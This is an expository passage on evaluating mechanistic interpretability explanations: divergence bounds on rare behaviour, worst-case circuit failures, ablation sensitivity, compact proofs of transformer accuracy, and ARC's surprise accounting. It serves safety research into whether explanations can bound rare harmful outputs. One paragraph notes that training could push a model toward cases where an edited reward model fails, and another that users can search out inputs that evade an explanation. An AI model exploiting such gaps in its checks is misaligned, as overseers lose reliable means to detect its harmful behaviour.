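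Further training to improve the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and these were often wrong. Strong predictors can already infer a good deal from the transcript, so trusting a false claim is more likely to make their predictions worse, while weak predictors may benefit from any extra guidance.

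## What does a small average error say about rare behaviour?

Fidelity, precision and uplift are averages over a set of test inputs, but some behaviour matters even if it is very rare. A chat model that gives dangerous help once in a million requests does so ten times a day if it gets ten million requests a day. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know whether the rate is one in a million or one in a thousand. An explanation can't be used to tell these rates apart unless its average error is tiny.

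### From a divergence to the probability of an event

Rudin's 90% agreement counts whole answers as the same or different. For models that output probabilities, the matching measure is *total variation*. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the target model's distribution $p$ and the replacement model's distribution $q$ give to any event $A$, where an event is any set of possible outputs:

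$$\delta = \max_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

If the replacement model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the target model does so with probability at most 0.11.

Researchers usually report the KL divergence instead. *Pinsker's inequality* turns it into a limit on total variation:

$$\delta \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

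In the earlier example, splicing swapped the probabilities of "grey" (40%) and "green" (10%). The total variation is 0.3, and the divergence is 0.42 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.46. The inequality also holds for averages over inputs, so if the mean divergence is 0.02 nats, the average total variation is at most 0.1. This limit is nearly exact for common events. If the replacement model gives some answer 50% of the time and the target model gives it 60% of the time, the divergence can be about 0.02 nats.

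By Pinsker's inequality alone, something that the replacement model almost never does could happen one time in ten. This is too pessimistic, because the KL divergence becomes very large when the target model often does something to which the replacement model gives almost no probability. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the overall rates of an event in the target and replacement models. A mean divergence of 0.02 nats then requires

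$$P \ln\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q} \le 0.02.$$

If $Q$ is one in a million, $P$ can be at most about 0.0029, or one in 350. That is much lower than one in ten, but still nearly 3,000 times the rate in the replacement model.

These figures are for a single token, and divergences add up over an answer. At 0.02 nats per token, measured along text that the target model writes, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 2 nats. Pinsker's limit is then 1, which rules out nothing. Under the more exact calculation, an answer with a probability of one in a million under the replacement model could occur up to about 18% of the time in the target model.

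The divergence may also be concentrated on a few inputs. *Markov's inequality* limits how many:

$$\text{share of inputs with divergence of at least } t \;\le\; \frac{\text{mean divergence}}{t}$$

If the mean divergence is 0.02 nats, at most 2% of inputs can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.2% can have 10 nats or more. So the explanation could match the target model perfectly on 499 inputs out of 500 and be completely wrong on the other, with a divergence of 10 nats. To guarantee that no more than one input in a million is off by 1 nat or more, the mean would have to be at most a millionth of a nat.

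### What a clean test record allows

Suppose an explanation and its target model agree on all 10,000 test inputs. If their true disagreement rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, which is about 5% at $r = 0.0003$. With 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 disagreements in a million uses. After $n$ tests without a disagreement, the limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million takes three million such tests. A single disagreement among the 10,000 raises the limit to 4.7 in 10,000.

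Testing the target model directly gives the same limit. If it answers 10,000 requests and none of the answers is harmful, its rate of harmful answers is at most about 3 in 10,000. Using the explanation can't improve on this if sampling is the only evidence that the explanation agrees with the model, because after 10,000 matching answers the two could still disagree on about 3 in 10,000 requests. Improving on it would take other evidence that they agree, such as a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* instead proposes estimating the rate of catastrophes from the network's structure, since random sampling is extremely slow when they are rare.

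### Inputs that someone chooses

All these limits assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in the test, the disagreement rate can be at most 100 times as high, so a limit of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3%. The test gives no limit for inputs that its source never produces.

Users can also search for inputs on which the explanation fails. If it fails on 3 inputs in 10,000, someone who tries prompts at random will find a failure after about 3,300 attempts on average, and can then use that prompt every time. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out that the search need not be deliberate. In their example, which they acknowledge is speculative for now, developers edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values.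 Training pushes the other model towards whatever scores well, and that may include cases where the edit fails.

A circuit found on one wording of a task can work less well on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built variants of four simple tasks and looked for a circuit for each variant. In one task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose in box C, and must complete "Box D contains the". They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant about as well as the circuit found on that variant. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in 7 it was true in neither. Any shortfall larger than the sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of the failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions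 about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) checked whether circuits in small image classifiers stayed close to the full network on every input within a small distance of the test images. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs did so in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with a proof at each step did so in every case, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for those chosen by sampling.

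### The worst cases of known circuits

To test a circuit, researchers *ablate* the rest of the model. They replace its contributions with averages over a set of prompts (*mean ablation*) or with values from another prompt (*resample ablation*, as in causal scrubbing).

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation to examine more than the average error of three published circuits. The first is the GPT-2 circuit for the Alice and Bob task. The second completes a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument. The third, also in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each task, they took a million random pairs of prompts, using one prompt as the input and the other for the replacement values. The table shows the KL divergence between model and circuit, in nats, with prompts paired as in the original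 studies.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Python arguments | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For the Alice and Bob circuit, the largest divergence is 8.83 nats, 15 times the average. If GPT-2 were nearly certain of a word, a divergence that large would mean that the circuit gives the word a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The inputs on which the circuit does badly look ordinary. In one, Jacob and Stephen have fun at the house, and then Jacob gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2's most likely next word is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob".

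With an average of 0.59 nats, Markov's inequality allows up to 24% of pairs to exceed 2.49 nats, but only 1% did. The later-year circuit had no serious failures in the sample. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was a permissible year, though not always the one GPT-2 preferred.

In a harder version of the test, any prompt could supply the replacement values, even one with a different object and place. The average divergence for the Alice and Bob circuit rose to 5.15 nats and the largest to 14.64. The circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They defend the harder version because the object and place play no role in the published account of the circuit. But some of the divergence comes from the second prompt, which supplies the replacement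 values, rather than from the input. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same second prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file" even though the input contained no such argument.

The largest divergence in a random sample is only a lower limit on the true worst case, but a sample can give an upper limit on a percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula by which 1,049 independent inputs are enough for 95% confidence that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the sample's 99.5th. The divergence on the remaining 1% of inputs could be any size.

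### Mistakes as a test of rare behaviour

A model's mistakes on an easy task are a convenient example of rare behaviour because researchers can collect enough of them to study. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 on 100,000 Alice and Bob prompts and scored only its choice between the two names. GPT-2 chose the wrong name 884 times. Under mean ablation, the four circuits they tested made the same choice as GPT-2 on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

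The original hand-built circuit reproduces 15.2% of GPT-2's mistakes and agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts. The rule "always choose the correct name" agrees with GPT-2 on 99.1%, although it uses no information about GPT-2 and predicts none of the mistakes. Overall agreement is therefore almost useless for judging whether an explanation covers behaviour that occurs in less than 1% of cases.

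Circuits may reproduce fewer of a network's mistakes than of its correct answers because the mistakes are close calls, which any approximation would get wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. Closeness explained the gap on some multiple-choice science questions, where a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B matched 80% of all the model's correct answers but only 47% of the close ones, compared with 55% of the mistakes. On the Alice and Bob task, the gap remained for every circuit. One circuit for the Python task had no such gap, reproducing 69% of the mistakes and 66% of the correct answers.

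Zhang and colleagues also repaired much of the hand-built circuit by adding attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong, the share of those mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%. The larger circuit matched 137 more of GPT-2's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. Adding these heads would therefore have barely improved the score in a search guided by average agreement. Zhang and colleagues found them by rewarding the reproduction of known mistakes, which isn't possible for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

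### What replaces the omitted parts

A circuit's score also depends on the ablation method. The researchers who discovered the Alice and Bob circuit reported that it recovers 87% of GPT-2's logit difference, which is the gap between the correct name and the other name in *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 does. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only some.

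Even whether one averages before or after dividing changes the score. Suppose that GPT-2's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Averaging the two separate scores, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The circuit doesn't match GPT-2 on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores also vary between prompts in the real data, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. Scores can be this large when GPT-2 hardly prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a related score is also unstable on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

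Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine the best circuit. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't have to include the connection. It does have to include it if ablation means setting the connection to zero, since that destroys the information. In the Alice and Bob task, mean ablation similarly preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so it tests only how the model chooses which name.

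A measured disagreement rate applies only to a circuit with a particular ablation method. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the hand-built circuit reproduced 15% of GPT-2's mistakes with mean ablation and 41% with resample ablation, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91%. Researchers may use whichever method gives the best match if they choose it before the final test. If they instead try ten methods on the same 10,000 inputs and report one that shows no disagreements, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 5 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000, because each method had a chance of showing none by luck.

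The examples used to find a circuit also affect which components it contains. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reduce this dependence by running the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components that appear in almost every run's result. They prove, at a stated confidence level, that these choices would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a few examples. The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate on unfamiliar images. But the guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, so it does not limit how often the circuit and the model disagree.

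### Claims that need no bound

Many uses of interpretability don't depend on a bound. Zhang and colleagues' repaired circuit supports the claim that the object being given can affect which name GPT-2 outputs. When they fed the added heads information about a snack instead of the actual object, such as a bone, the circuit output the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. They don't know which property of the object matters, and the finding doesn't bound how often GPT-2 errs, but it gives someone debugging the model a specific thing to vary next.

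A claim such as "this feature is active when the behaviour occurs" can be useful in the same way. Suppose a feature was active in all 30 known cases of some harmful behaviour and is active on 1% of ordinary requests. If the behaviour occurs once in a million requests, ten million requests will contain about ten cases. Checking the roughly 100,000 requests on which the feature is active would probably find most of them, whereas checking 100,000 at random would probably find none. If the feature is a poor guide, the time spent checking is wasted.

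The claim supports much less when the feature is inactive. A feature that was active in all thirty known cases could still miss 9.5% of future cases, at 95% confidence, even if those resemble the known ones. People may also find ways to avoid activating it. The claim is therefore enough for choosing which transcripts to read first or which prompts to add to a test, because someone checks the result and a mistake does little harm. It isn't enough to justify releasing a model without other safeguards, or no longer checking the requests on which the feature is inactive.

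## Can an explanation yield a proven bound on behaviour?

Testing a sample of inputs can bound a network's failure rate only for similar inputs, whereas a proof can also cover inputs unlike any that were tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The proofs can also be used to judge the explanations, because a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

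### A transformer that finds the largest number

The task is to read K numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The main experiments use four numbers, so there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its vectors have 32 dimensions. It gives its answer at the last position. If we ignore the small effect of position, its logits for the numbers $t_1, \ldots, t_4$ are

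$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{e^{s(t_4,\,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_4,\,t_j)}}\; c(t_i) \;+\; d(t_4).$$

The *query-key* part of the head is the table $s$, which determines how strongly the last number attends to each number in the sequence. The *output-value* part is the table $c$, which lists what a number adds to each of the 64 logits when it is attended to. The term $d$ is the direct path, through which the last number affects the logits without passing through the head.

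According to the explanation, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. Attending to a number raises its own logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. For the sequence 50, 49, 20, 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the logit for 50 is roughly 12 higher than the logit for 49. The direct path's entries are typically 2.5, which is too small to change this. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

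### From weights to a guaranteed accuracy

The proofs rely on a verifier, a computation $V$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. For each verifier, Gross and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for every network of this shape:

$$V(\text{weights}) \le \text{true accuracy}.$$

The full proof for one network consists of this theorem and a record of running $V$ on the network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations $V$ performs. The explanation determines the design of $V$, including which cases it treats together and which parts of the network it approximates.

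The verifier replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would reduce accuracy most, instead of with averages. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. A false explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy, though the same explanation might score 100% in causal scrubbing.

Two proofs need no explanation of how the network works. The trivial proof shows that accuracy is at least 0%. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations.

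A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Take a sequence with largest number $m$, last number $q$ and two other numbers $x$ and $y$. For a given wrong answer, let $v_x$ be what $x$ contributes to the right answer's lead when attended to, and let $w_x$ be its attention before normalisation. The head's contribution to the lead is then

$$\frac{A + w_x v_x + w_y v_y}{B + w_x + w_y},$$

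where $A$ and $B$ collect the terms for $m$ and $q$. Now consider the simpler sequences $(m, x, x, q)$ and $(m, y, y, q)$. Adding their two numerators gives twice the numerator above, and adding their denominators gives twice the denominator. The original fraction therefore lies between the other two. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases, so if the network is right on both simpler sequences, it is right on the original as well.

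The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a smaller third one. This count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic. To account for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

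Their sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all these triples by using a gap $g$ and treating all numbers at least $g$ below the maximum as one group. The verifier assumes that the smaller numbers attract the most attention and do the most damage that any member of the group could, even if no single number does both. It counts a sequence as wrong if any other number is less than $g$ below the maximum. A gap of 6 in every case would by itself limit the guaranteed accuracy to about $(59/64)^4$, or 72%, because the other 28% of sequences contain a number that is too close. The table compares proofs for four-number sequences, with operations rounded to a power of two and accuracy averaged over the 151 networks.

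| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Almost none | 0% |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheap limits on attention and direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last proof is no shorter than the one above it in a network of this size, but the computation it requires would grow more slowly in networks with wider vectors.

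The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

Testing would give a better figure for average accuracy. Ten thousand random sequences would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that these 20-number networks are more than 99% accurate. But the proof identifies particular sequences on which the network is certain to be right, so a user can check whether a given sequence is one of them, which Rudin's judge could not do for a defendant. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses among those sequences. Strictly, though, it applies only to exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of the computer's rounding to future work.

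### How the bound grades the explanation

Understanding a network shortens the proof because the verifier can treat less of the network as an arbitrary table. Brute force treats the whole network as a table with 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, about a billion entries. The cubic proof uses separate tables for attention, copying and the direct path, which have about 13,000 entries including the small corrections for position. Gross and colleagues call the number of entries the *unexplained dimensionality*. Among their 102 proof strategies, the ones with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to give shorter proofs.

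Understanding a network can also raise the guaranteed accuracy without lengthening the proof. Suppose one quantity is near +10 for some values of a number $y$ and near −10 for others, while a second quantity is always near the opposite value. Each stays within 1 of these values, so their sum is never below −2. A verifier that minimises them separately gets −11 for each, a total of −22, because the two minima occur at different values of $y$. Someone who knows that the first quantity depends almost entirely on $y$ can subtract its average for each $y$ and add that average to the second quantity before minimising, which raises the lower bound to −2. This step raised the average accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

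Explanations that fit a network more closely give better guarantees. If attention depended only on the size of the attended number, a single direction would account for the whole query-key table. Gross and colleagues measured how close each network comes to this by the ratio of the table's largest component to its second largest, which averages about 620. For one family of proofs, the guarantee rises along a fitted line from 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 59% at 750. The ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in this percentage between networks.

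Guarantees are a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are the same length. Brute force gets the best guarantee without any explanation. Across all the strategies, more understanding goes with weaker guarantees, because people use it to write shorter proofs, which lose more information.

Even then, the bound depends partly on the proof-writer's skill. In one proof, Gross and colleagues approximated the direct path by its main component and used a standard inequality to limit the remainder. This guaranteed correct answers on only 0.0003% of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 57, presumably ones with four equal numbers. A better inequality for the same remainder raised the guarantee to 63.3%. Someone who had tried only the standard inequality might have wrongly concluded that the explanation was poor.

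### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues name *compounding structureless errors* as the main obstacle to compact proofs. These errors come from parts of a network that look like noise. They may do little harm in practice, but a proven bound has to allow for all of them being as large as possible at once, unless the proof rules that out.

A simple sum shows how quickly this assumption becomes costly. Suppose an explanation leaves out $n$ small terms, each either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ depending on the input. If all the signs agree, the total error is $n\varepsilon$. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the average squared error is $n\varepsilon^2$, so the typical error is $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives:

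| Omitted terms | Typical error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the right answer leads by 5, independent errors from 100 terms would overturn it on fewer than one input in a million. A proof that doesn't use the errors' signs must allow for a total error of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any input. Checking the signs on each input would avoid this, but would mean returning to brute force.

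Matrix products have a similar problem. The network computes its query-key table by multiplying four matrices: the vectors for the last number, the query weights, the key weights and the vectors for the attended numbers. A cheap proof keeps the main directions of each matrix and tries to limit the effect of the remainders without multiplying them out. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainders look like noise. Multiplied together, they change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the true error is worth only about a quarter of a step between numbers. The limit that a proof can establish depends on the method:

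| Method | Limit on the error | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and compare entries | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the remainders and find how far the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find how far each remainder can stretch a vector and multiply the four factors | 43 | 6 |
| Use a cheaper overestimate of each factor | 2,732 | 390 |

The last limit is useless because the numbers run only from 0 to 63. Each factor describes its own matrix reasonably well, but multiplying the factors assumes that every matrix stretches exactly the direction in which the previous one had the largest effect.

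Gross and colleagues found a better method, which tracks differences between entries instead of lengths. It lowers the limit to 5.67 without multiplying all four matrices. The version that needs the least computation, an amount proportional to the number of weights, gives a limit of 97. When they also used a quickly computed limit for the direct path, the guaranteed accuracy for this network was 64% with the first version and 29% with the fastest. An error of 97 equals about 14 steps, and a gap of 14 would by itself cap the guarantee at 40%.

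All this happens within a single attention head, but in a deeper network each layer can amplify the errors of earlier ones. If a proof overestimated the error by only a factor of two at each layer, and these factors multiplied, its bound for a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B would be about 67 million times the true error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer, so more interpretability research may not remove the problem.

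### Group operations and numerical integration

Gross also advised a project on networks that learn the operation of a finite group. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. For example, the ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because doing two rearrangements in a row gives another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote and ran compact proofs to check their explanation of such networks. Each input is a pair of group members, so the 120 rearrangements of five objects give 14,400 inputs. Brute force is easy at that size, so compact proofs are mainly useful for testing the explanation.

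The number-picking networks have no MLP, but Gross and colleagues planned to extend their method to one-layer transformers with an MLP, trained on modular addition. These networks also take pairs of numbers as inputs, and if the numbers are below 113, a common choice, there are 12,769 pairs. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, earlier accounts of these networks either treated the MLP as a black box or listed its output for every input. A complete list is accurate, but it compresses nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs.

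The newer explanation is that the MLP performs *numerical integration*, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with each neuron supplying one. This structure can keep errors from accumulating. If a curve's slope is at most $L$ over an interval of length 1, then $n$ equal-width rectangles whose heights match the curve at their midpoints miss the area by at most $L/(4n)$. This worst-case error shrinks as the number of neurons grows, whereas the worst-case error from $n$ unexplained terms of fixed size grows in proportion to $n$. A trained network's neurons are not perfectly spaced, so a proof also has to allow for the irregularities.

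### Circuits with guarantees

Gross and colleagues prove that a network is accurate, whereas Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit matches the full network. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use an automated verifier to check whether any input in a stated range makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Starting from the full network, they try removing one component at a time and keep each removal for which the verifier can prove that no such input exists.

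The main results compare only the logit of the correct class or, for the network that helps steer an aircraft on a runway, its single output. Each range covers three test images and every image that differs from one of them by no more than a small amount at any pixel. The components are neurons or filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image.

| Images | Components in the network | Change allowed per pixel | Tolerance $\delta$ | Components in the circuit, on average |
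|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 6.8 |

The guarantee is fairly weak even within these ranges. A difference of 2 logits changes the odds between two classes by a factor of about 7, so the circuit and the network could still predict different classes. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition based on the top class's lead over the second, and the circuits for that condition needed 12 neurons on average.

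The circuits found were larger for wider ranges. When the allowed change per pixel for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On the runway images, doubling the allowed change to 0.01 produced circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. The search removes components in a fixed order, so smaller circuits may exist, but the trend suggests that a small circuit can match these networks only on inputs very close to particular images.

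Hadad and colleagues also address the problem that a circuit's score depends on what replaces the omitted parts. In a separate test, the circuit must match the network on the original images for all values of the omitted parts that some input in the range could produce. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed in 33% to 63% of cases. The proven circuits always pass, but on the images of everyday objects they contain 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

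A related method can show that a circuit is close to the smallest possible. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the match, and adding components to a matching circuit never does, then every matching circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues find many such groups, then compute the smallest set that includes at least one member of each. No matching circuit can have fewer components than this set, and in some runs on the digit network the search had already found a circuit of exactly that size.

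The explanation doesn't shorten these proofs. Each check includes the full network, so a verifier that can handle it could probably check the network's behaviour directly in the same range with less computation. The proven circuit is still useful to someone who wants to know which components matter near an image.

### Could proofs work for large networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". Its main objection, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. For example, a neuron in an image network may detect curves using an earlier curve detector. To prove that the later neuron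 will respond, researchers must rule out other neurons that cancel the earlier one's signal. They normally assume that no neurons do this unless they find some that do.

ARC also argues that the absence of structure is hard to prove in general. A tenth of the digits of π seem to be zeros, as expected if the digits were random, but nobody has proved that this holds in the long run. ARC therefore looks for estimates that assume there is no structure beyond what people have found, and revises them if more is found.

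However, the claim about π covers infinitely many digits, while a network has finitely many weights, and some kinds of cancellation in a finite object are easy to prove. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and every entry is +1 or −1. If we know only the size of the entries, we can't rule out that the matrix stretches some vector by a factor of 1,000. If the signs are random, the maximum stretch is almost certainly about 63, and a computer can establish this for a particular matrix in seconds. That bound holds for every input vector and doesn't assume the signs are random. But real networks have nonlinear steps between their matrices, and we know of no comparably fast calculation for a long sequence of such steps.

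Gross and colleagues regard loose bounds as evidence of gaps in understanding, but their own results show that some looseness comes from poor technique. Better technique lowered the bound on the same leftover error from 2,732 to 5.67. Even a very long proof could be practical if a developer would spend as much on verifying a model as on training it. Developers could also train networks to be easier to verify, as some researchers have done with image classifiers. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as automated verifiers improve.

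The computation needed for a proof still rises steeply with model size. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A proof whose number of steps grows with the cube of the vocabulary size would need at least $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ steps for one attention head, and one that grows with the square would need about $6.6 \times 10^{10}$. The quadratic proof is far more practical, but in the number-picking task, moving from cubic to sub-cubic proofs lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 95% to 70%.

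Current explanations of language models also leave much larger remainders than the ones in that task. For the cross-layer transcoder on Anthropic's 18-layer model, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the variation that the transcoder is meant to reproduce. A proof would have to bound the largest error, not the average, and assume that it points in the most harmful direction at every layer, so the proof could guarantee almost nothing. ARC's objection therefore seems right for today's explanations, but the replies give some reason to expect useful proofs for small components or for networks designed to be verified.

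Proofs about language models also need a formal definition of the behaviour, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a harmful answer. A proof could instead bound how often a second network would label the answers harmful, but that bound would not cover harmful answers that the second network fails to recognise.

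## Can an estimate without a proof do better?

A proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out, so its bounds loosen as the omissions add up. ARC proposes estimating instead. A *heuristic explanation* is a formal argument that identifies some structure in a network and gives a best guess at a quantity, such as the network's accuracy, by assuming there is no other structure. The guess changes if someone finds more structure, whereas a proven bound remains valid.

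In the earlier example with 100 small omitted terms, a heuristic explanation would be based on independent signs and give an estimated error of about 1, while a proof could only guarantee an error of at most 10. If the signs turn out to agree on some inputs, the estimate is wrong for those inputs and needs revising.

ARC has tried estimating accuracy without a proof for the number-picking transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. Its explanation roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds but, unlike those bounds, could be too high.

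### Surprise accounting

Proofs can be graded by their length and the tightness of their bounds. For heuristic explanations, ARC uses a single score in bits, which it calls *surprise accounting*. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry 10 bits. The score is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

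The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. If the explanation depends on a gate being an OR when it could equally well have been an AND, that adds one bit to the term.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true/false inputs. The circuit has two halves, each of which reads all eight inputs and combines them in pairs through seven AND and OR gates. Some connections also have NOT gates, which reverse a value. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

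Without an explanation, each of these outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.415 bits. The total, including the bit for the explanation, falls to about 107 bits.

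The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight places where the inputs enter, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, and at the seven later places either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start from opposite values. If the AND and OR gates were random, each layer would halve the correlation between the halves, from −1 at the inputs to −1/8 at the final gate. Both halves would then be FALSE with probability $0.25 \times (1 - 1/8)$, or about 0.219, and the circuit would output TRUE 78.1% of the time. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe, one for each pair of connections, and shortens the description of the outputs by 15.08 bits, so it hardly changes the total.

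But it does prepare for the last step. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Reversing a gate's inputs and swapping AND with OR reverses its output, so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE. Accounting for the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits and leaves no surprise.

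| Structure pointed out | Estimated share of TRUE | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 78.1% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
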